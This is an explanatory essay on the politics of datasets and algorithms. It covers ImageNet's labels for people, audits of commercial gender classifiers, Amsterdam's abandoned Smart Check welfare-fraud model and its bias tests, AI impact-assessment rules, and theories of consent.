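ImageNet, an influential dataset that a team from Princeton and Stanford published in 2009, contains about 14 million photographs in some 21,800 categories. Researchers use it to train classifiers, which process the labelled photographs and adjust themselves until they can reproduce the labels. According to *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), senior colleagues thought the project too ambitious for Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor, and reviewers rejected her funding proposals.

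The team built it using categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller had developed in the 1980s. WordNet arranges nouns in a hierarchy (a coffee table is a kind of table). The team typed each noun into image search engines, in several languages. Only about one result in ten was right, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the images. A worker saw a word, its definition and a set of photographs, and clicked on the ones that matched.

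Workers could therefore reject a photograph but not a category, even one that a photograph cannot show, such as "philanthropist." People also tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture contains something. Search engines made this worse by returning the most distinctive pictures, so a search for "Bahamian" would bring up people in traditional costume.

In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay about ImageNet's categories for people, which included Bad Person, Call Girl, Drug Addict and Convict. One photograph of a child in sunglasses carried the label "failure, loser". The hierarchy also put "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which it put under "sensualist". They released a web tool, ImageNet Roulette, that applied the categories to photographs people uploaded of themselves, and some users received racial slurs. Crawford and Paglen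 objected both to the insults and to the assumption that a person's character is visible in a photograph.

ImageNet's maintainers were already reviewing these categories, and largely agreed. For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues had twelve graduate students read all 2,832 categories for people. The students judged 1,593 of them (56 per cent) unsafe. Some were slurs or obscenities. Others, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", were ordinary words that could cause offence if software applied them to a stranger. The original team had removed words that WordNet described as offensive, but many offensive words remained. The maintainers planned to delete the unsafe categories along with their 600,040 photographs.

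The maintainers next asked paid workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the remaining 1,239 words brought an image to mind. Only 158 scored 4 or more, and the maintainers recommended training classifiers on those alone. Fewer than 6 per cent of the original categories passed both checks. Even this test was lenient, because "daughter" got a perfect score although nothing in a picture distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

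Yang and colleagues also trained a standard classifier on 143 of the categories that the students had considered safe. On average it was more accurate for words that were easy to picture. But it was 89 per cent accurate for "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times. The workers had approved pictures of ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell apart from photographs of people. An engineer who looked only at the accuracy would have thought this one of the better categories.

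Most software trained on ImageNet never learned the worst labels, because researchers usually work with a subset of 1,000 categories from a yearly competition. The only categories of people in that subset are scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. But the full set was public for a decade, and other collections used the same word list. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) describes an audit of one of these, Tiny Images. The audit led its makers to withdraw the collection, but this did not remove the copies other people had already downloaded.

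### Male or female

Many companies have sold software that labels a face male or female, for uses such as counting the women who stop at an advertisement. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three of these products. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and grouped them by sex and skin colour. The best-known test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, about 80 per cent in one and 86 per cent in another, so a test using them could hide a high error rate for people with darker skin.

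All three companies released new versions after seeing the results. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the share of faces that each product labelled with the wrong sex.

| | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
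| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The companies made this improvement within months, which suggests the gap came mostly from how they had trained and tested the software. Publishing the errors gave the companies a reason to fix them.

In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker ran 2,450 Instagram photographs through commercial services, including those of Amazon and Microsoft. They used 350 photographs for each of seven hashtags that people had applied to their own gender. The services identified gender correctly about 98 per cent of the time for people who had tagged themselves simply as men or women, about 87 per cent for trans women, about 70 per cent for trans men, and never for people who had tagged themselves as agender, genderqueer or non-binary.

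People who post selfies with such hashtags may not be typical, so the figures for trans men and women could differ in another sample. The zero would be the same in any sample because the services had only two labels to give.

The repairs that followed *Gender Shades* cannot make software with only two labels, male and female, correct for people who are neither. Suppose a company tests its repaired software on 490 women, 490 men and 20 people who are neither. Even if it makes no mistakes about the men and women, whatever their skin colour, it mislabels the other 20. The company may not notice, because the people who prepare a test normally use the same two labels as the software. They would either leave the 20 out or record them as men and women, and the software could score 100 per cent. Buolamwini and Gebru's test also used two labels, since they were checking products that did.

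The software usually reports how confident it is, but that does not help much. With two categories the scores add up to one, so a score of a half for each means that the face resembles the men and the women in the training pictures about equally, not that the person is neither. Adding a third category would not work either, because two people can look alike and describe their gender differently. Yang and colleagues let their labellers choose male, female or unsure, but "unsure" described the labeller's difficulty rather than the person, since it covered blurred photographs as well as people whose appearance did not fit the other two options.

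In Winner's terms, the unequal error rates were a fault in the system's form, which the companies could correct by building it differently. The missing category leads to his earlier question of whether to have the system at all, because software can estimate how a stranger would perceive someone's gender, but only the person can say what it is.

There is a good argument for keeping some labels of perceived gender. Image searches for occupations exaggerate the real imbalance between men and women, and nobody could have discovered this without counting the men and women in the results. Yang and colleagues labelled people in ImageNet to measure which groups it left out. They thought it would be wrong to publish the labels for individual pictures, and planned a tool that would let researchers rebalance a category without seeing those labels. Unlike a commercial gender classifier, which is made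 to label individuals, an audit can work with totals.

Such a label can affect who gets searched at an airport. The American body scanners that came into wide use around 2010 required an officer to press a button for male or female before each scan. The software then flagged anything unexpected for a body of that sex, and an officer searched that part of the body by hand. In *Design Justice* (2020) the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is trans and non-binary, describes being searched whichever button the officer presses. In 2022 the Transportation Security Administration announced new software that checks for weapons without requiring an officer to enter the passenger's sex.

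### The politics of datasets

*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), by Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton, adapts Winner's title, as Lucy Suchman's *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) had done. Suchman's paper opens with a quotation from *The Whale and the Reactor* and discusses the Coordinator, an office message program that had people tag their messages with categories such as requests and promises. She argued that when categories come from outside a group, they discipline the people who have to use them, and that inventing one's own categories can be an act of resistance.

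Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who had developed the ideas behind the program, replied that she had misunderstood it. Winograd (1994) compared the tags to accounting procedures. He argued that members of a large organisation cannot clear up every ambiguity in person, so they need some shared categories to cooperate at all. He was right about that, and it applies to image collections too, since researchers could not compare their classifiers without a common set of labels. But people in online photographs neither choose nor see the labels they are given, whereas workers who used the Coordinator chose the tags for their own messages and could see them.

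Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton started from about 500 image datasets that researchers had built for computer vision, and studied 114 of the papers that announced them. Wherever the datasets recorded gender, they used only two categories. The makers tended to value efficiency over care and to present their labels as universal and impartial, and they said little about who had chosen the labels or in what setting. The study draws on Winner's idea that something people build can contain political decisions even if its makers see only technical ones. It applies this idea to datasets, which most engineers had regarded as raw material even though their makers decide such things as how many genders to record.

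Papers of this kind are short and include only what the makers thought worth reporting, and they may have considered more. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) had already proposed writing a history of each collection to learn who made it, why, and whose values influenced the choice of data.

### Removing the categories

Some companies have since stopped offering the labels. In February 2020 Google removed "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service, which now returns "person", and told developers that appearance does not reveal gender. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the features of its face software that inferred gender, age and emotion, though it kept some for an app that describes the world to blind people. Amazon kept the two labels, with non-binding advice that customers not use them for decisions that affect a person's rights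 or access to services.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has gone further for certain categories, prohibiting systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies even if the software is accurate and treats every group alike. This is close to Winner's demand that a society exclude some technologies altogether.

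The ban has exceptions for police work and for labelling lawfully obtained image collections, so researchers can still check whether a collection includes enough dark-skinned faces. The ban does not cover gender. Software that infers gender from a face probably falls into the Act's high-risk class, which will bring duties to test and document the system, but those duties do not apply yet. The Act also requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating, but does not expressly require them to show people the categories.

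That omission matters because people can contest a classification only if they know about it, as Farrell and Fourcade (2023) point out in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. They give the example of American lenders, who before the 1970s openly refused credit to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black. Anyone could see this on a map. Individual credit scores replaced that system and gave rejected borrowers much less to organise against. Apartheid's categories, though brutal, were known to every South African.

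### Models without a fixed list

Newer image models have no fixed list of categories. OpenAI's CLIP, released in January 2021, learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. A user types in possible descriptions, and the software scores how well each one matches the picture. The user therefore chooses the categories, rather than the people who built the dataset.

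*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI that introduced CLIP, showed how much this choice matters. The researchers gave CLIP 10,000 photographs of faces and a list of descriptions by race and gender, to which they had added several animals and the words "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP matched about 14 per cent of the Black faces with an animal, against less than 8 per cent for any other racial group. It also matched about 18 per cent of the people aged 20 or under with one of the crime words. When the researchers added "child" to the list, without changing the photographs or the model, CLIP matched far fewer young people with animals or crime words.

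Chatbots that can process images write their own descriptions, so the user need not supply any. The descriptions depend on patterns in the training data and any limits the company has set. When OpenAI added images to GPT-4 in 2023, it trained the model to refuse requests for conclusions about a person that the picture could not support. A chatbot can also avoid the problem of the two labels by describing someone's beard and red coat without mentioning gender, or by using the words the person prefers if the user supplies them.

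But these models are harder to inspect. Twelve students could read every label for people in ImageNet and strike out the bad ones, but no one can read every description a chatbot might write. An auditor has to submit thousands of photographs and look for patterns in the answers. The training text is also far larger than WordNet and much less tidy. When Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, a public collection of the kind these models learn from, they found pornography, misogyny and ethnic slurs in its pairs of pictures and captions.

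The fixed list can also return when an organisation uses one of these models. A shop that wants statistics on its customers may tell the model to answer only "male" or "female", because its database has a column with those two values. The model then works like the old classifier, and customers cannot tell from the camera how many answers the database allows.

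## Amsterdam's attempt to examine a welfare-fraud model before using it

Winner wanted citizens to study a technical system before anyone adopted it, and to ask who would gain power from it and who would lose power. Between 2019 and 2024 Amsterdam came unusually close to doing this with Smart Check, a program for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city consulted welfare recipients, tested the program for bias, tried it on real applications and then dropped it.

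Most of the evidence comes from the city's own documents and from a joint investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and ran tests for them on data it could not legally hand over.

### The childcare-benefits scandal

Amsterdam had reason to be careful. Parents in the Netherlands can claim a state benefit towards childcare, and the national tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims to check. The model counted not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished version of the MIT Technology Review article, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants.

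Officials used the model to choose whom to check. The consequences were so severe because they and judges read the law to mean that a parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of the childcare bill, could have to repay the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

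Compensation has also been hard to get right. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises a report in the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims of the scandal. NRC relied on seven people close to the matter and on internal emails and memos.

Other Dutch systems had failed. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a national program that linked government databases to look for possible fraud. The judges held that the program violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) discusses the case. Rotterdam used a model between 2017 and 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to reinvestigate. The model ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency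 in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

### What Smart Check was to decide

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The investigation may delay the applicant's money. In more than half of these cases, investigators find nothing wrong.

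Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the stated aim was to prevent debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

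The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets and income, housing, earlier welfare claims and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, describes what would happen after the model flagged an application. One employee would check that the application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. A wrongly flagged applicant would still have to go through the investigation, even if the final decision was correct.

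The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a score for each characteristic and adds the scores together. An official can see how much an applicant's assets, for instance, added to the total. This made it much easier to interpret than the Rotterdam model, which combined more than 60 characteristics in ways that are hard to separate.

In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, an article in a Dutch law journal, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) doubted that this would help an applicant much, because the score for each characteristic still comes from complex statistics that somebody contesting a decision would struggle to follow. They also could not find out why the city had chosen machine learning, or why it had not considered a simpler set of written rules.

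### Choosing a measure of fairness

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which covered only people whom officials had already found suspicious. City staff had also labelled which cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If staff had been harsher on one group, the model could learn the same bias.

The city therefore tested the model for bias, but first it had to say what bias meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the newsroom's account of its methods, shows how the first version scored on four measures:

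| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the third measure and everyone else worse on the other three. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, which Northpointe defended using the third measure and ProPublica criticised using the fourth.

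Amsterdam chose the second measure, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. It rejected the third because that measure mainly concerns the efficiency of the model's predictions. The choice was reasonable, and officials made it openly, which no one in Broward County did.

However, it can hide a difference in how often people with nothing to investigate are flagged. In this data, about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 53 per cent of the Dutch ones (the second row of the table divided by the fourth). If the city had succeeded and wrongly flagged exactly 15 per cent of each group, it would still have flagged 37 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (15/40) and 28 per cent of the Dutch ones (15/53). An honest applicant would care more about those figures. The gap would be much smaller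 among ordinary applicants, because most people in every group have done nothing wrong.

### Testing and reweighting

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were also wrongly flagged more often than women.

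The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few governments do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. A model trained on these records may learn to treat signs of a non-Western background as reasons to investigate. The usual remedy counts each Western case that deserved investigation as 1.25 cases (50/40) and each non-Western one as 0.83 (50/60), then swaps these weights for cases that did not. Each group then appears to have 50 of each kind, so background no longer helps to predict the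 result.

The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the third measure in the table became more unequal, which is mathematically unavoidable when groups differ in how often their applications have real problems. The gap between full-time parents and people without children also grew on the fourth measure. The city did not notice because its bias test did not include parenthood.

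### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time the people it flagged faced real investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more people for investigation than before, and the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others.

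Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research website, is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to beat the old method, that false positives fell and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The two accounts cannot both be right about false positives, because more investigations with the same success rate mean more people investigated for nothing. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail, but its figures came from calculations that the city ran and could not always reproduce exactly. A clean comparison between the model and the caseworkers' screening was also impossible because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced that screening during the pilot.

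The model probably flagged too many people because more than half the cases in its training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. If half the training cases deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.3 times the average odds. If 7 per cent is also the true share in the real population, the average odds there are 7 to 93, and 1.3 times that gives a probability of only about 9 per cent. A higher cut-off would have fixed the excess flagging.

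The bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22 per cent difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. A model that treated both sexes alike would still produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

"Inconclusive" may have been an accurate description of the bias test, but the city still ended the project because it had required that the model not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model met this condition. Whereas Robodebt claimants in practice had to prove that they did not owe money, Amsterdam had to prove that its software was fair, and 1,600 applications were too few for that.

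De Koning and others wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project instead. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

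Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Winner's questions are about new systems, so a city that asks them can still leave an equally unfair old system in place because nobody has to propose it.

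### What the welfare recipients objected to

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, which first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021, advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

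It gave three main reasons. Some of the variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory. The city would process a great deal of personal data to find few problems, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. And the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The developers were largely able to deal with the first objection. They dropped age and reduced the number of variables. Two months after the council's letter, they found the bias against migrants in their own test, and reweighting removed most of it from the test results. Removing a variable only partly solves the problem because, as Meuwese and colleagues note, every characteristic is related to some degree to a protected one such as ethnicity. But statisticians can at least measure the effect and reduce it.

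A more accurate model could only partly meet the second objection. It would lead to fewer investigations of honest people, but it would still have to score every applicant to find the few whose applications were wrong. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much one values the privacy of the other 97 per cent.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised another problem. The city had made the model fairer to migrants as a whole, but the model might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city could in principle test for this, but the groups would soon become too small. If 400 of the 1,600 applicants were migrant women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them, that would be 40 women, or about four in each of ten neighbourhoods, which is far too few to tell unfairness from chance.

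The third objection, which no amount of data could have answered, was that elected city councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after the city had been working on the project for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

De Zwart also questioned whether a government may judge citizens by what other people did in the past, and in November 2023 he advised the city to stop. Amnesty International goes further. It wants to ban governments from all use of risk-profiling algorithms, and wants agencies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). If Amnesty is right, even a perfectly unbiased Smart Check would have been wrong, so in Winner's terms this is an objection to having the system at all.

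De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have approved the model, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. Even if that is true, their objections could still be right. Anke van der Vliet, one of the members, said they had wanted to know whether the model was to their advantage or disadvantage. The city's projections did not settle that question, which is close to Winner's question about who gains and who loses. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on the rising cost of living and on the paperwork recipients must file whenever something in their lives changes.

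De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The national benefits agency has an algorithm that is also meant to help people. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), published on 5 December, the agency has used it since 2022 to identify parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help.

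Even so, the national audit office warned in May 2025 that the agency could use what parents told their advisers for other purposes, including fighting fraud. Colleagues who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. The agency still uses the algorithm and has not entered it in the public register, so parents cannot check how it works.

### Whether examination has become an institution

Amsterdam's procedure has not become permanent. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) says an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check.

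Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for a successor to the Participation Council. The new council has six to twelve members, appointed by the city's executive, and can advise on plans and projects whether or not the executive asks. The executive must consider advice that arrives on time but need not follow it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes the members who learned how to question Smart Check.

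The city had also completed a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms. Meuwese and two colleagues argue that such assessments help officials list a system's effects but give no guidance on weighing them against each other. They propose that independent panels of experts and affected people publish reasoned judgements on particular cases, which other authorities could learn from. All three are involved with Algorithm Audit, a foundation that runs such panels. Its judgement on Rotterdam's model allowed risk profiling only under strict conditions, preferably alongside random checks.

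Canada and the European Union have made some form of assessment a legal or administrative duty. Canada's federal government has required one for automated decisions since 2020, and the EU's AI Act includes a fundamental rights impact assessment.

| | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks | A long questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards, which produces an impact level from I to IV | A description of how, when and how often the system will be used, whom it may affect, the risks to them, human oversight, and what happens if harm occurs |
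| Who answers | The federal department that wants to use the system | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scores or for life and health insurance |
| Is the public heard? | The department must publish the results but need not ask the people affected | The Act encourages organisations to involve them but does not require it |
| Can anyone refuse? | A level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | The organisation must notify a regulator but does not need its approval |

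The Canadian level affects how a department may use a system. At levels III and IV, for example, a human must make the final decision. But the department scores its own system, and it can lower the score by promising enough safeguards. A system that starts at 55 per cent of the maximum, which is level III, drops to level II if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards. Some of those points are for general good practice, which may do little about the particular harm. The rules also apply only to federal departments, while provinces run most welfare, so they probably would not have covered a Canadian Smart Check.

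The EU's AI Act would class a system like Smart Check as high-risk, because public authorities would use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the Act required a stricter assessment. Most organisations would have had to notify representatives of the people affected and give them six weeks to respond. An organisation that could not find a way to reduce the risks would have had to abandon the system. The final Act kept neither requirement. Regulators can still order an organisation to correct or withdraw a dangerous system, but they would usually notice the danger only after a welfare applicant had been harmed.

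These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to the National Law Review. Much of what a high-risk system must do will also depend on technical standards. Meuwese and colleagues note that private organisations write most of these standards and sell them, so the public may have to pay to read them.

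Amsterdam did more than either set of rules requires. It consulted welfare recipients, compared the software with its staff, and gave the model to journalists. Both sets of rules would let a department record the risks and go ahead without consulting anyone outside it. Even in Amsterdam, the people Smart Check would have affected could only give advice. Open Research Amsterdam presents the project as an example of citizen participation in which the Participation Council gave "valuable input", although the council's main advice was to stop and the city started the pilot anyway.

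Researchers have tried putting the whole decision to members of the public. *Better Together?* (2024) describes a study in which 43 people received explanations of an Austrian program that predicted how likely unemployed people were to find work. Some met in groups of three to five, and others were interviewed alone. They then had to decide whether the public employment agency should use the program. Their answer could not affect the real program, which Austria had put on hold in 2021 after objections about privacy. But a city could give a panel like this the same task before it builds anything, and agree in advance to accept a refusal.

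AI companies have run similar experiments on the written rules they use to train language models. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Roughly half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. A small model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on the company's, and showed less social bias in a standard test. When Anthropic trained its Claude 3 models, it kept its own list and added one principle from the public's, on respect for disabled people. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge chatbot answers, then changed some of its rules and declined to change others. Rules in plain English are much easier for the public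 to discuss than Smart Check's scores, but the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

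## Is "social contract" the right comparison?

Winner took the phrase "social contract" from a tradition in which agreement makes power legitimate, so it is fair to ask who agreed to what. Amsterdam's Participation Council studied Smart Check and advised the city to stop, but the pilot went ahead. If the program was a contract, one side had rejected it. The moulders, the tomato pickers and the Robodebt claimants didn't even have the chance to object beforehand.

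### Nobody signed

Chung and Schiff (2025) explain in *AI and the Social Contract* that political theorists distinguish three kinds of consent. Explicit consent is a clear and deliberate agreement, such as an immigrant's oath of citizenship. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from someone's actions. Locke thought anyone who used a country's roads or held land under its laws had accepted its government, at least until they left. Hypothetical consent is consent nobody has given. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He thought such a choice could justify the rules.

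Hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to a road system or a power grid, so most of Winner's contracts have to be tacit. David Hume made the best-known attack on the idea of tacit consent in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that staying in a country shows consent only if the person believes there is a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot leave. Hume compared him to a man whom sailors carry aboard a ship while he is asleep, and argued that the man does not accept the captain's authority by staying when the only way off is to jump into the sea and drown.

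Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep, is in much the same position as Winner's sleepwalkers. Someone who buys a car because the nearest job is twenty miles away has not endorsed a city built for cars. Hume thought the truest example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. Winner's contracts don't meet that standard, because people learn the terms only after signing.

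Winner can accept all of this. Locke used consent to show that people are bound to obey, whereas Winner used the idea of a contract to complain that people had accepted terms without examining them. He never argued that living with a machine obliges anyone to obey it. Contract law has a similar problem with the conditions that people accept online without reading. Under European consumer law, a court can refuse to enforce an unfair term that a company wrote in advance, even if the customer clicked "I agree". The judge looks at how the term affects the balance between the two sides. Winner's questions about power and justice likewise concern a technology's effects, so citizens can ask them whether or not anyone agreed to it.

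For new systems, however, Winner does want real agreement from citizens or their representatives, and here Hume is harder to answer. He pointed out that in the Revolution of 1688, which gave England a new king and queen, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. Most of the ten million went along willingly, but they were not given the choice. A council of citizens examining a new power grid would also decide for millions of others, including people not yet born. Hume wrote that if human generations replaced one another all at once, like silkworms and butterflies, each could choose its own government. Because people are always dying and being born, newcomers have to fit in with what they find. Later generations therefore cannot consent through a review held before the system is built, and they need chances to examine it again.

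Hypothetical consent avoids the problem of numbers because the test is what anyone could accept. It explains quite well what was wrong with Robodebt, since nobody who might one day lose a job would agree to let the government average their wages and bill them for the difference. In other cases it gives no clear answer. In the example of the road with two clinics and 102 households, two of which are far from the rest, people who did not know which household would be theirs might put the clinics next to the two large groups, which makes the average journey 0.4 kilometres instead of 4.9. Or they might move the clinics to cut the longest journey from 20 kilometres to 5. Rawls, who was thinking about a society's basic institutions, argued for guarding against the worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi thought people in this position would choose the best average.

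The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that even if people would agree to something under imagined conditions, that gives nobody permission to impose it on them in reality. This is a strong objection to using hypothetical consent to justify building a system, but a much weaker one to using hypothetical refusal as a reason not to build it. If the people who would have to live with a system could reasonably refuse its terms, that counts against the system, and Winner needs only this when he asks for some technologies to be excluded.

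### Whether only people have politics

A contract also has terms, and on one common view a bridge or a computer program has none, because only people want things or hold power. The American philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this view in a 2014 article, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* sets out the argument before replying to it. Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of some state of affairs, which motivates them to act. He argues that if made things contained values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by examining the things, but they can't find any.

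Pitt imagines the blueprint of one of Moses's overpasses and asks someone to point to the value in it. They might point to the height, but that is only one of many numbers on the drawing, which also gives the depth of the roadbed. The finished bridge doesn't show the value either, since it consists of bricks, stones and pavement. Pitt asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He adds that one object can mean different things to different people. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career. The engineers' decisions did reflect their values, but so does every human decision, and Pitt thinks it trivial to say so. He also worries that people who talk about the values of machines will blame the machines for their own actions.

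Miller answers that values in built things are worth talking about because they last. Much of the New York subway relies on stairs, with few lifts and narrow platforms crowded with columns. Its designers could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving water mains and cables. Miller also proposes identifying values by evidence. On this proposal, a thing embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a function that serves the value, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features.

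Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's story about Moses is true. On the historical evidence, the parkway bridges would probably fail Miller's test, because the ban on buses and a wish to save money could explain their height.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds most of Miller's replies unconvincing and argues instead that Pitt's mistake is to treat a bridge as a purely physical object, with a weight and a shape. A hammer can be bad, but you can't tell that from its physical properties alone, because being bad at something depends on having a function. Biologists find out by observation that the heart pumps blood, and people can find out in much the same way what spikes on a city bench are for. Heyndels adds that a thing can acquire a harmful function that nobody intended. This fits Winner's view that neglect can shut people out as effectively as a deliberate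 plan.

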